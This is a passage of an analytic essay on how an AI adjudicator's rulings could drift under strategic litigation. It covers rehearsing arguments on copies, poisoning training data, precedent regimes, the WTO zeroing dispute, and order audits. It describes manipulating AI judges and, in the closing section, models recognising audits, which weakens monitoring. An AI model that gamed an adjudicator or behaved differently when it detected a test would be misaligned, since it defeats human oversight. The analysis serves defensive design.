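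An AI adjudicator might learn of its past rulings through retrieval, in which a search program finds rulings that resemble the new dispute and adds them to the text the model reads before deciding. The search can introduce drift, for instance if a bloc describes its dispute in words chosen to bring up precedents it favours. Engineers could delete a ruling from the database so that the model decides the next dispute without it, but later rulings that relied on it would remain. If a ruling that permitted a charge of 0.34 had led the adjudicator to permit 0.38, deleting the first would leave the second in place. To find these later rulings, the engineers would need a log of which rulings the model had read before each decision.

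Developers could instead train the model on the record, as the American Arbitration Association did with its past awards. The model might then learn tendencies that aren't visible in any single ruling. If selective settlement had skewed the record, these could include a false impression of who usually wins.

Outsiders can also try to influence training data. A speaker on a panel covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* described how Google computer scientists found that an attacker could plant a false fact in a model for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains.

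Drift from training is the hardest kind to reverse. Engineers would have to return to a version of the model that predates the suspect rulings and retrain it without them. Training can also defeat the designers' choice of regime. They might instruct the adjudicator to decide every dispute afresh from the charter, but if the model was trained on its past rulings, those rulings would still influence each decision.

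Designers could also formally bind the model to past rulings. A separate program would store the record as a ranking of reasons, in a form like Horty's, and reject any draft ruling that contradicted that ranking. Rulings could then drift when somebody translated a dispute into factors. If a skilled advocate persuaded the model that a leaver's treatment was not mistreatment, the program would apply the ranking to the wrong facts. Rulings could also drift if the reasons were too broad.

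A formal constraint would make repairs precise. Engineers could delete a ruling, recalculate the ranking and list every dispute that the ruling had controlled. Until they deleted it, the adjudicator would have to follow the ruling even after coming to consider it a mistake.

A working system would probably combine these methods, which would complicate any repair. Deleting a ruling from the database would not remove its influence from a model that had also trained on it.

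### Rehearsing on a copy

Lawyers have always tried to predict how a judge will react. If the judge is an AI, they might also be able to practise on it beforehand, which they cannot do with a human judge. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning and analysis as its AI arbitrator. One party uploads its materials and receives a non-binding simulated decision. According to LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026), parties can use it to refine their legal or negotiation strategy.

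Rehearsal is most valuable in close disputes. Suppose one in four of the arguments the bloc might submit would win. If it submits one at random, its chance of winning is 25 percent. If it first tries ten independent drafts on a copy of the adjudicator, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. This assumes that the copy and the adjudicator always rule alike and that the bloc can predict its opponent's argument. In practice the gain would be smaller, but the leading models in Suttle and Lillis's study changed 11 to 18 percent of their rulings merely because the arguments swapped places, so the bloc would have some inconsistency to exploit through rehearsal.

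Rehearsal could also reveal quirks that lawyers would be unlikely to guess. The side that made more separate arguments won 55 to 59 percent of the time when the Qwen models judged, but only 43 to 45 percent when Gemini 3 Pro did.

A computer can also search for procedural tricks. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) trained AI litigants in simulated lawsuits where they could request documents, file motions and seek sanctions. The litigants found sequences of moves that followed every rule but ran up the opponent's costs or put it under time pressure. The simulated judge was a statistical model with fixed tendencies, so the experiment shows that such searches can find weaknesses in procedure, but not whether they can find weaknesses in an AI judge's reasoning.

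Copies would also improve the forecasts that selective settlement depends on, but they could help the bloc's opponents just as much. If a copy consulted the charter, a leaver could ask it whether a charge of 0.55 was lawful instead of inferring the answer from the bloc's two staged disputes. A small community with no specialist lawyers could rehearse as often as a rich one if the designers gave everybody equal access.

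If equal access let both sides know in advance how the adjudicator would rule, they would have little reason to ask for a ruling, and the record of rulings would stop growing. Denying everyone access might not work either, because a rich bloc could train a model to imitate the adjudicator using its published rulings.

AI also makes disputes cheaper. Thompson (2026) argues in *Hyperlaw* that people will therefore settle less often, which will give courts more opportunities to change precedent. Suppose a leaver and the bloc are arguing over 20,000. The leaver expects a 60 percent chance of winning, and the bloc thinks the leaver's chance is 50 percent. If each would spend 3,000 on a hearing, the leaver should accept anything above 9,000 and the bloc should pay up to 13,000, so they can settle. If a hearing costs each of them only 300, the leaver wants at least 11,700 and the bloc will pay at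 most 10,300, so the adjudicator has to decide.

More rulings would fill some of the gaps a bloc could exploit. But a bloc that expected to lose 200,000 from an adverse ruling could still offer far more than 11,700 to prevent it. Thompson also expects that overloaded courts might raise their fees or restrict who can sue, and either measure would affect poor communities most.

### One mind in place of many judges

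In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many AI systems that make or apply law depend on a handful of underlying models. Their decisions would share the same values and flaws, so legal doctrine would become biased and brittle. A charter with one adjudicator would be an extreme case. The Cardozo theorem depends on different judges' biases cancelling out, and a single adjudicator would have no other judges to offset its biases. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that choosing an AI model for legal work means choosing between competing philosophies of contract, and recommends checking important advice against several models.

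A single adjudicator has advantages. A bloc can't choose a friendlier judge or wait for a vacancy, and two communities with the same dispute should get the same answer. But because the adjudicator need not retire, a bloc's knowledge of its quirks would not go out of date.

Current models are replaced far more often than judges. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their follow-up tests, so they had to use its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Communities that wanted a stable adjudicator would need control over the model. Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI to help decide their disputes might name a "model of record" in advance.

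With only one adjudicator, a mistake takes effect everywhere at once. Missouri's judges, by contrast, were free to depart from Maryland's ruling for Donald Murray. Such disagreement can be unfair to the people involved, but it also shows higher courts that an answer is open to doubt. If a bloc found an argument that misled the adjudicator, its members could all use it on the same day, and there would be no other court to reject it. Engineers could repair the fault just as quickly, but only after someone noticed it.

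The adjudicator's power to enforce the charter could make mistakes harder to challenge. Kolt fears that AI might punish even trivial offences so reliably that people who wanted to contest a law would face sanctions before a court heard them. Test cases often begin with a breach, as when Homer Plessy sat in the white carriage. If the adjudicator blocked every exit charge above 0.30 before anyone paid it, no community could start a dispute by charging 0.31. That would stop the bloc's small steps, but also prevent a community with good evidence that the limit was too low from challenging it. Designers could avoid the problem by letting communities ask for a ruling on a charge before imposing it.

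### Reopening the record and noticing a campaign

An AI adjudicator could re-decide its whole record with little effort, so it could correct old mistakes without waiting for someone to complain. But the case files would still reflect the tactics that shaped the record. If the bloc's advocate had written the better argument in most disputes, re-deciding them from the same papers would largely reproduce the bloc's victories. The adjudicator could instead commission new arguments of equal quality for both sides. It could not do this for disputes that the parties had settled in private, because it would have no papers to read.

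Frequent revision would also make it harder to rely on the law. Kolt points out that AI could change legal rules faster than people could learn them. A community that paid for its members' schooling believing it could charge 0.40 might find the limit back at 0.30 a week later.

An AI adjudicator with a record of every dispute could compare who had brought each one and which ones they had dropped. This might expose staged disputes and patterns of settlement that a human judge would seldom see. But a litigation campaign rarely depends on judges being unaware of it. The justices who decided *Brown* knew that NAACP lawyers had organised the litigation, and those who decided *Janus* knew who had argued *Knox* and *Harris*.

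How the adjudicator responds to a campaign matters more than whether it notices one. Ruling against every suspected campaign would penalise legitimate ones like the NAACP's, while a clever bloc would avoid suspicion by acting through communities that seemed unconnected to it. It would be safer to look for questions the campaign had kept from being decided. If the bloc had settled every dispute over charges between 0.25 and 0.90, the adjudicator could treat that range as undecided and invite other communities to bring disputes within it. The experiments by Posner and Saran and by Suttle and Lillis gave models one dispute at a time, so they do not show whether current models could recognise a campaign.

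### Would a far more capable adjudicator see through it?

Some evidence supports expecting a superintelligent adjudicator to be immune to these problems, even if present systems are not. In Suttle and Lillis's study, whose judge models mostly date from 2025, the most capable models were already much harder to move with a one-sided argument than the smaller ones. A very capable adjudicator would not conclude from rulings at 0.30 and 0.90 that a charge of 0.55 was lawful. If it knew how accurate the bloc's forecasts were, it could also correct for selective settlement by using the bloc's win rate to estimate the share of disputes the bloc deserved to win.

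Greater intelligence would not supply the missing evidence, however. The adjudicator might know that 40 leavers had accepted payments to drop their claims without knowing how the exit charges had affected their lives. To find out, it would need the power to investigate, which the charter might not grant.

Intelligence would not necessarily settle what "unreasonably hinder" means either. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that people who dream of a machine that interprets a constitution objectively misunderstand both AI and constitutional interpretation. When communities disagree about how much the freedom to leave is worth, the facts and the text may support several answers. In such close calls, Posner said, he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A bloc could concentrate on these disputes, where even a better reasoner would find no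 error in a ruling in its favour.

The bloc would also have access to better AI. An advocate as capable as the adjudicator might find arguments that weaker opponents could not answer. However intelligent the adjudicator became, an argument that persuaded an exact copy of it would probably persuade the original, so restricting access to copies would remain important.

Training poses a different problem because it shapes the standards the adjudicator uses to judge arguments. If the adjudicator learned a slanted theory of the charter, greater ability might only help it apply that theory more consistently and defend it better.

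The communities would also need a way to check that the adjudicator had resisted manipulation. Posner warns that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision, and Kolt warns that people may be unable to follow the reasoning of a much more capable system. If the adjudicator raised the limit on exit charges to 0.50, it might explain that it had allowed for every tactic the bloc had used. A captured adjudicator could give the same explanation, and the communities might be unable to tell whether theirs had been captured.

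Even an adjudicator that correctly recognised drift could reverse it only if its designers had left it free to depart from its past rulings.

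## Whether treating past rulings as binding helps or hurts

An adjudicator that isn't bound by past rulings could undo drift, but a bloc could also bring back any point it had lost and hope for a different answer. How much this matters depends on how often the bloc can try again and what it loses with each defeat.

### Twenty attempts at one point

Suppose the bloc wants the adjudicator to accept that a community may recover whatever it spent on a member who leaves. The adjudicator thinks this misreads the charter, but the bloc has a 10 percent chance of winning each time it argues the point. That chance is plausible, given how often even the leading AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's study changed their rulings when the arguments swapped places. The bloc can raise the point in 20 disputes.

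If the bloc's wins and losses are both binding, the first dispute settles the matter, so the bloc has only one attempt, with a 10 percent chance of establishing its reading.

If no ruling affects later ones, the bloc can expect to win two of the 20 disputes. After each win, it has to argue the point again in the next dispute.

Now suppose that a win binds but the bloc can distinguish away every loss. It can then keep trying until it wins once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, its chance of fixing the rule within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at the seventh attempt.

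To model persuasive rulings, suppose also that each ruling adds one to the winner's side of the odds, which start at nine to one against the bloc. Winning the first dispute would raise the bloc's chance in the next from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, and losing it would lower that chance to 1 in 11. Early luck would then have a lasting effect, but the bloc would still win two disputes on average.

| How rulings affect later disputes | Average wins in 20 disputes | Chance of no wins at all | Chance that the bloc's reading becomes binding |
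|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 12% | 0% |
| They persuade | 2 | 31% | 0% |
| Wins and losses both bind | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Wins bind, losses do not | 12 | 12% | 88% |

The average number of wins stays at two as long as the adjudicator treats wins and losses alike, although binding rulings concentrate those wins into an unlikely run of 20. The average rises to 12 only when wins bind later rulings and losses don't, so the main danger in this example is the unequal treatment.

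A rule for distinguishing past rulings that looks even-handed could still let the bloc escape its losses while its wins stay binding, because a ruling can be distinguished only in a later dispute. A small community that loses to the bloc may not have another dispute for decades. The bloc writes its own exit terms, so after a defeat it can add a longer notice period or a signed consent form and argue that the next dispute is different. In Horty's account of precedent, one new factor on the bloc's side is enough to reopen the question.

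The bloc would probably escape only some defeats. If it escapes a share *e* of them, and any other defeat ends the campaign, its chance of fixing the rule within 20 attempts is 0.1 × (1 − (0.9*e*)²⁰) / (1 − 0.9*e*).

| Share of defeats the bloc can escape | Chance of fixing the rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 88% |

The bloc's defeats protect well against capture even if it can occasionally get around them. The chance of capture rises steeply only when the bloc can get around nearly every defeat.

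### The same threats under three regimes

Relitigation is only one of the bloc's tactics, and the regimes perform differently against the others.

| Threat | Adjudicator decides afresh | Past rulings persuade | Past rulings bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged disputes that leave a gap in the record | Mislead only people who plan from the record | Sway the adjudicator somewhat | Settle the charges they cover, and more if the adjudicator extrapolates |
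| Settling disputes that the bloc would lose | Leaves other communities less informed | Skews the evidence the adjudicator weighs | Prevents adverse precedents from existing |
| A better advocate | Helps in one dispute at a time | Helps a little in later disputes too | Can win a lasting rule with one success |
| One-sided commentary on the charter | Takes effect at once | Meets some resistance from old rulings | Has to get round old rulings first |
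| A friendlier replacement model | Takes effect at once | Meets some resistance from old rulings | Inherits rulings it would not have made |

Deciding each case afresh protects best against tactics that distort the record of past rulings, because the adjudicator doesn't rely on that record. It protects least against anything that changes how the adjudicator reads the charter, because no earlier ruling constrains that reading. Binding rulings protect best against such changes and least against a distorted record. Persuasive rulings give some of each protection, in proportion to the weight the adjudicator gives them.

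The last row of the table resembles an argument about human judges. *In Defense of Stare Decisis* (Gentithes, 2009) points out that judges who interpret a constitution in good faith reach opposite conclusions in the closest cases, so neither side can earn public trust by claiming to have the right method. Gentithes thinks a court earns that trust by not changing its decisions every time its membership changes. If the bloc got the adjudicator replaced with a friendlier model, binding precedent would similarly limit what the new model could do.

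Gentithes also answers the legal scholar Michael Stokes Paulsen, who regards precedent as corrupting. Paulsen argues that the constitution is the supreme law, so a precedent that contradicts it is not law at all. Gentithes replies that the text often gives no clear answer. This is a good reply where the words are as vague as "unreasonably hinder", but it doesn't justify keeping a ruling that plainly contradicts the charter.

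### What binding rulings protect

A binding ruling ends repeated attempts, and it also holds the winner to the rule it won. If the bloc established that communities may charge 0.50, other communities could charge the same amount to anyone who left them for the bloc. That would do little to restrain the bloc if many people wanted to leave it and few wanted to join.

Binding rulings also let people plan. *Legal efficiency and consistency* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2019) models this benefit using property rights. A court that wants people to invest would like to promise that they can keep the proceeds. But after they have invested, a judge who looks only at the best result from then on is tempted to protect them less. Because investors expect this, they invest too little.

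The same could happen with exit charges. Communities might pay for long educations on the understanding that they could recover the cost from anyone who left. An adjudicator that decided each case afresh might conclude every time that the person's freedom to leave mattered more than money already spent. Each ruling could be reasonable, but communities would respond by paying for less education.

In the model, some judges always follow precedent and others try to maximise welfare. Precedent restrains the welfare-maximising judges, because they know that a lenient ruling today may bind a precedent-following judge later. This makes the law more consistent than when judges work from a statute without precedent. But people are still better off under the statute when nearly all the judges are of one kind, as would be the case with a single adjudicator.

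Anderlini and colleagues also find that courts with precedent adapt slowly when circumstances change, and adapt less if they expect the change to be temporary. Courts that work from a statute don't adapt at all in the model, so precedent performs relatively better when changes last. An AI that decided each case afresh from a loosely worded charter could adapt much faster than those courts, but it would have more trouble making promises that people believed.

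The remaining argument for treating past rulings as binding is that it makes departures visible, because an adjudicator has to announce that it is overruling a precedent. But an adjudicator can also depart from a precedent without announcing it, by distinguishing the current case from the earlier one. An adjudicator with no power to overrule would have even more reason to rely on fine distinctions, so a very strict rule could make legal change harder to see.

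### What binding rulings cost

In the relitigation example, the bloc had the same 10 percent chance in every dispute, but a bloc that chooses which dispute comes first can do better. Suppose it finds a poor community with a rich leaver and rehearses its argument on a copy of the adjudicator, raising its chance in that dispute to 40 percent. If rulings bind, it will win 8 of the 20 disputes on average, because the first ruling decides the other 19. If the adjudicator decides each dispute afresh, the bloc will win an average of 0.4 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.3.

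Wins and losses bind equally in this example, and the bloc still gains. Equal treatment after a ruling therefore isn't enough protection if one party controls which dispute produces the ruling. Making losses final protects reliably only when opponents, chance or the adjudicator help determine which dispute comes first.

Binding rulings also make each case worth more to the bloc, while the leaver's stake stays the same. Suppose 20,000 is at stake in every dispute. If a ruling affects only one dispute, improving the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 2,000 to either side. If the ruling decides all 20 disputes, the same improvement is worth 40,000 to the bloc but still 2,000 to the leaver, who has a stake in only one. The bloc therefore has more reason to hire better advocates, and to pay the leaver to settle if its own case looks weak.

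Binding precedent also makes honest mistakes last longer. Suppose the adjudicator misreads the charter on a tenth of new questions. If its rulings bind, every later dispute about those questions is decided wrongly. If it decides each dispute afresh and its errors are random, a tenth of the disputes about every question are decided wrongly. The average error rate is the same, though people may prefer predictable mistakes to random ones.

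The comparison changes if the adjudicator improves. A later model that misread the charter only 2 percent of the time could apply its better judgment to every dispute if it decided afresh, but binding precedent would force it to keep repeating its predecessor's mistakes. AI systems have been improving quickly, so this is a stronger objection to binding an AI than to binding a human court.

### Zeroing at the World Trade Organization

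The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers the best real-world evidence on these arguments. Its members, mostly national governments, have different economic systems but accept the same trade agreements, which are very hard to change. From 1995, a member could take a dispute to a panel of trade experts. The losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom heard each appeal. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

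The longest dispute over precedent concerned zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. A country may impose these duties on goods that foreign firms sell there for less than they charge at home, if the sales harm its own industry. Suppose a Canadian sawmill charges 100 for a load of timber at home and sells one load in the United States for 90 and another for 110. Its average American price is also 100, so officials who count both sales in full find no dumping. Under zeroing, they count the sale at 90 as 10 of dumping and the sale at 110 as 0 instead of −10. This gives 10 of dumping on sales of 200, a margin of 5 percent.

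A panel under the earlier trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, had upheld zeroing. *A WTO Panel Openly Rejects the Appellate Body's "Zeroing" Case Law*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, says the negotiators who created the WTO left no clear rule about it. The Appellate Body then ruled against zeroing in one setting after another. The table lists the main appeals.

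| Year | Challenger and defendant | Where the Appellate Body rejected zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | India against the EU | Investigations that compare average prices |
| 2004 | Canada against the United States | The same kind of investigation |
| 2006 | EU against the United States | Periodic reviews of existing duties |
| 2006 | Canada against the United States | Investigations that compare individual sales |
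| 2007 | Japan against the United States | Other reviews, including those for new exporters |
| 2008 | Mexico against the United States | Periodic reviews again |
| 2016 | South Korea against the United States | A special method for exposing hidden dumping |

The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) describes how the reasoning changed. In 2004 the Appellate Body relied partly on the phrase "all comparable export transactions", which the agreement uses only for comparisons of averages, to conclude that officials must assess a product as a whole. It later applied that idea to methods for which the agreement does not use the phrase. The panel in Japan's case objected that the Appellate Body had not explained the shift.

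This account comes from the losing side, but the change it describes fits the definition of drift, since the ban grew while the text stayed the same. The evidence for slow capture is weaker, because governments with different interests brought the cases and no single bloc controlled their order. The EU had used zeroing until it lost to India, then challenged the American version. Japan brought its challenge only in late 2004, after Canada had won.

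USTR takes this timing as a sign that neither had previously believed in a ban. The timing would also fit if both governments had just learned their rights from a ruling. Either way, India's victory gave other repeat players a precedent they could use against the United States.

The United States kept defending zeroing, and before 2008 it persuaded four panels that the rules allowed at least some forms of the practice. The Appellate Body reversed all four. The United States had much better than a 10 percent chance of winning before a panel, but none of those wins became a lasting rule.

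### The demand for "cogent reasons"

The panel in Mexico's case knowingly contradicted the Appellate Body. Mexico argued on appeal that this breached the panel's duty. The EU agreed, and wanted the Appellate Body to make clear that panels were obliged to follow its rulings. Thailand warned that members would otherwise have to appeal every dispute, at a cost that would hurt developing countries most. Chile also disliked the panel's approach, but argued that panels were only expected to follow the Appellate Body's rulings, so a panel broke no rule by departing from them.

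In *United States – Final Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel from Mexico* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that its reports bound only the parties to a dispute, but said that panels were not free to disregard the reasoning in them. The WTO agreements promise "security and predictability", which the Appellate Body took to mean that the same legal question should get the same answer "absent cogent reasons". It said it was "deeply concerned" about the panel's decision but did not find that the panel had breached its duty.

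They also didn't define a cogent reason. Ridi (2020), in *United States—Anti-dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada*, describes how later panels tried to. One consulted a dictionary and decided that the threshold was high. Another suggested that a reason might be cogent if the members had formally adopted a different interpretation, or if the old one had proved unworkable, conflicted with another rule or rested on a factual mistake. Neither panel found such a reason in the case before it. Saggi and Wu write in *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing* that another panel, in a dispute over Brazilian orange juice, followed the zeroing rulings largely to preserve stability. Although the standard stopped short of formal stare decisis, it had much the same effect on panels for about a decade.

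The United States objected that the Appellate Body had invented the "cogent reasons" standard. The agreement that founded the WTO gives the members collectively the "exclusive authority to adopt interpretations", and other provisions forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' obligations. In 1996 the Appellate Body had itself concluded that earlier panel reports did not bind later panels. The United States argued that the standard left governments stuck with mistaken readings from disputes they had taken no part in. It did not object to panels citing earlier rulings that they found persuasive, so in effect it was asking for past rulings to be persuasive rather than binding.

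Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, also complained that WTO members were using lawsuits to win concessions they could never have obtained by negotiating. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, quoted this remark in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020). If he was right, binding precedent had encouraged strategic litigation by making each victory more valuable.

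Defenders of the Appellate Body worried more about what would happen without the standard. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, accepted that the Appellate Body should feel free to revisit its rulings, but questioned how they would stay consistent if two groups of three members gave the same term different meanings. Crowley, Howse and colleagues argued that the WTO's structure and basic principles required panels to follow Appellate Body decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* mentions other defences, including the vagueness of the agreements and the flexibility inherent in interpreting any treaty.

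The two sides also interpret the loss rates differently. USTR noted that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and that the country had lost up to 90 percent of the disputes members pursued against it. But Kucik, in *The Crisis in Geneva*, calculated that the American loss rate was 89 percent, close to the 92 percent average for all members. Governments probably bring mostly disputes they expect to win, so a high loss rate is weak evidence of bias against any one defendant.

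### From objection to deadlock

The United States acted on its objections by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it could do because every WTO member must agree to them. The Trump administration began blocking them in mid-2017, according to WilmerHale's *WTO Panel Issues Mixed Decision in Softwood Lumber Dispute* (2019). By April 2019, only three of the body's seven seats were filled, the minimum needed to hear an appeal.

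That month a panel openly departed from the zeroing rulings in another Canadian timber dispute. The dispute concerned a special method that officials may use when an exporter hides cheap sales to some customers behind expensive sales to others. The method compares the average home price with the price of each export sale. In the sawmill example, the sale at 90 is 10 below that average and the sale at 110 is 10 above it. If officials must offset one against the other, the result is zero, as it is under the ordinary method. The panel reasoned that a ban on zeroing would make the special method useless, and that the negotiators could not have intended this.

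The panel wrote that it had "convincing or cogent reasons" for disagreeing with the Appellate Body, in a passage reproduced by *The Evolving Role of Precedent in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2019). The United States had won on zeroing but still asked the panel to remove both a statement that the general ban was "well established" and the reference to cogent reasons. According to Ridi, the panel agreed to the first request and refused the second. He thinks the panel should have explained what made its reasons cogent, because the standard means little if a panel can meet it just by believing the old ruling was wrong.

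Canada appealed, but the Appellate Body lost its quorum on 10 December 2019, when two members' terms ended, and never heard the case. The panel's report has never taken effect, and nobody has reviewed its decision to depart from precedent.

The deadlock has lasted since. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia presented a proposal from 132 members to start filling the vacancies. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that this was the group's 102nd attempt. The United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations between 2000 and 2019. The other members replied that talks about reform were no reason to leave the posts empty.

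Those talks have achieved little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the American delegation asked other members to consider whether a reformed system was possible. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but only for disputes among themselves.

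Outside that arrangement, a party that loses at the WTO can now block the panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a dispute over its tax credits.

### How far the WTO's experience carries over

The zeroing cases support the claim that firm precedent stops repeated attempts. If each panel had decided for itself without being reversed, zeroing would have been lawful in some disputes and unlawful in others, and the United States would have had good reason to keep trying.

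But the "cogent reasons" standard probably didn't produce the ban. The Appellate Body had rejected zeroing in five appeals before it announced the standard in 2008. Its members might well have kept rejecting it if precedent had been only persuasive, because they still believed their own reasoning. The standard mattered mostly for panels, which sometimes disagreed with the Appellate Body. An AI adjudicator with no lower courts would have no equivalent of these panels, unless cheaper copies of it settled routine disputes.

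Besides precedent, American complaints included late rulings, second-guessing of panels' factual findings and several interpretations unrelated to zeroing, so the WTO's experience isn't proof that binding precedent alone leads a powerful member to disable a court. It does show that a rule can remain stable for years while support for the court that made it collapses.

The conflict was probably worse because rulings were hard to correct by other means. WTO members can overturn the Appellate Body's reading by adopting an interpretation of their own, but in practice they do this only by consensus. The United States tried to negotiate a change to the zeroing rulings, but any government that benefited from them could block it. A charter that communities could amend only unanimously would create the same problem, so treating past rulings as binding would be more dangerous under it than under a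 charter that a large majority could amend.

An AI adjudicator has no seats to leave empty, so a community that lost before it might instead refuse to approve a new model, withhold its funding or try to withdraw from the charter. If the adjudicator's enforcement powers made all of these impossible, the system would be more stable than the WTO, but a community that had lost unfairly would have no way to make the other communities reconsider.

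### Between binding and free

Existing courts offer several compromises between binding precedent and complete freedom. Under Article 59 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, a decision binds only the parties and only in that case. International law in general has no rule of binding precedent (stare decisis), as the Cato Institute (2019) notes, but tribunals still consider past rulings so that governments can predict how later disputes will be decided.

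A charter with a rule like Article 59 would meet one of the main American objections, because no community would have to accept a reading it never had the chance to oppose. The rule would also stop the bloc from reopening a dispute it had lost. But the bloc could still raise the same point against a different small community each time and expect two wins in 20 attempts. Designers could forbid a party that had lost a point from raising it against anyone, but the bloc's members could then take turns raising it.

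*Jurisprudence constante*, the civil-law practice of following only a settled line of rulings, would make the bloc's task much harder. Suppose the adjudicator followed a reading only after three consecutive rulings in its favour. If the bloc had a 10 percent chance of winning each dispute, its chance of such a run in 20 disputes would be less than 2 percent. Selective settlement would weaken this protection. If the bloc could foresee every defeat and pay its opponent to settle first, no losses would interrupt the run, so any three wins in the 20 disputes would be enough, and its chance would rise to 32 percent.

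The WTO's rulings on zeroing would have passed a test of this kind, since there were five in a row by early 2007. But four different members had brought those cases. An adjudicator could require that a settled line of rulings include disputes between unconnected parties, which a bloc would find harder to arrange than a series of its own wins.

From 1898 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, treated its own decisions as strictly binding, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In a Practice Statement of 1966, the Lord Chancellor announced that the judges would still normally follow their earlier decisions but would depart from one when it appeared right to do so. They would consider the danger of upsetting contracts and property arrangements made under the old rule. The judges used this power sparingly, and they usually wanted more than a belief that the earlier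 decision was wrong.

A similar power would add little risk of capture if the adjudicator used it as rarely. Even if the adjudicator reopened one in ten of the bloc's defeats and none of its victories, the bloc's chance of setting the rule would rise only from 10 to 11 percent. The risk would grow if the adjudicator reopened rulings whenever a party asked, because the bloc could afford to ask far more often than anyone else. The adjudicator could instead choose which rulings to review, and review those that favoured the bloc as readily as those that went against it.

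It would also need a clearer test than "cogent reasons". The WTO panel's suggestions are a reasonable start, since one can check whether a ruling has proved unworkable or rested on a factual mistake. Under such a test, a ruling could be reopened by evidence that a permitted exit charge was trapping people in communities they wanted to leave, but not by a cleverer version of an argument the bloc had already lost.

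## Ways to detect and limit drift

A power to reopen past rulings is useful only if someone notices which ones need it. Engineers could look for them with an order audit, in which fresh copies of the adjudicator decide the same disputes in shuffled order.

### Shuffling the docket

In an example with invented numbers, the adjudicator permits only exit charges up to 0.04 above the highest it has already permitted, which is 0.30 at the start. The bloc defends charges of 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.50, in that order, and wins every time. Those five disputes could have arrived in 120 orders. If 0.38 comes before 0.34, the adjudicator forbids it, and the highest permitted charge stays at 0.34 because 0.42 is then too big a step.

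| Highest permitted charge at the end | Orders that lead there, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | 60 |
| 0.38 | 40 |
| 0.42 | 15 |
| 0.46 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

Only the bloc's own order reaches 0.50, and the average order ends at about 0.37. This result in an audit would be strong evidence that the order of the disputes had moved the limit.

Real copies would be less regular. If each copy departed from the original's ruling one time in ten, only 59 percent of reruns in the true order would reach 0.50. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes checks for this kind of noise, which also apply to an order audit. Auditors would compare two batches of reruns in the true order, which should differ only by chance. They would also feed the copies a campaign of known strength, such as one designed to raise the limit by 0.05, to see whether the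 audit detects it. Auditors who find no drift should report how much they could have missed.

The copies of the model used in an audit must not have been trained on the rulings under audit, or they may reproduce those rulings instead of deciding the disputes afresh. Engineers would therefore have to keep old versions of the model. They would also need the full papers for every dispute and enough computing power to decide each one hundreds of times.

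### Disputes that never reached the docket

Shuffling the order of disputes cannot reveal disputes that nobody brought. The bloc staged two disputes, winning at 0.30 and losing at 0.90, which put the apparent limit at 0.60 in either order. The audit also misses selective settlement, because the defeats the bloc avoided by settling do not appear in any shuffle.

Auditors can repair this by adding disputes that the bloc did not choose. Suppose they draw hypothetical charges at random between 0 and 1, and copies of the adjudicator decide each one from the charter. Properly read, the charter allows nothing above 0.30. Every draw between 0.30 and 0.90 adds a ruling against the charge and lowers the apparent limit. Five draws bring it from 0.60 to about 0.38 on average, ten to about 0.35 and twenty to about 0.32. A fall that steep would suggest that gaps in the record had kept the apparent limit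 high.

This works only if the copies decide from the charter. Copies that extrapolated from the record would permit a hypothetical charge of 0.50, since 0.30 is the nearest precedent, and the audit would reproduce the distortion it was meant to detect. The repair also gets harder when disputes have more features, because random draws then leave wider gaps between cases. Dutz and colleagues suggest studying a version of their model in which randomly drawn cases keep arriving alongside the litigator's, but they do not analyse it.

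Settled disputes give auditors real facts that they would not have thought to vary with random charges. In the earlier example, the bloc settled 50 of its 100 disputes and won 40 of the remaining 50. If copies also decided the settled disputes, they would find for the bloc in 10 and against it in 40, and its share of wins would drop from 80 percent to the 50 percent it deserved. Auditors could do this only if the parties had to file their evidence even when they settled.

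### Copies that recognise an audit

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts from tests and from real conversations and coding work. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest version did best. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

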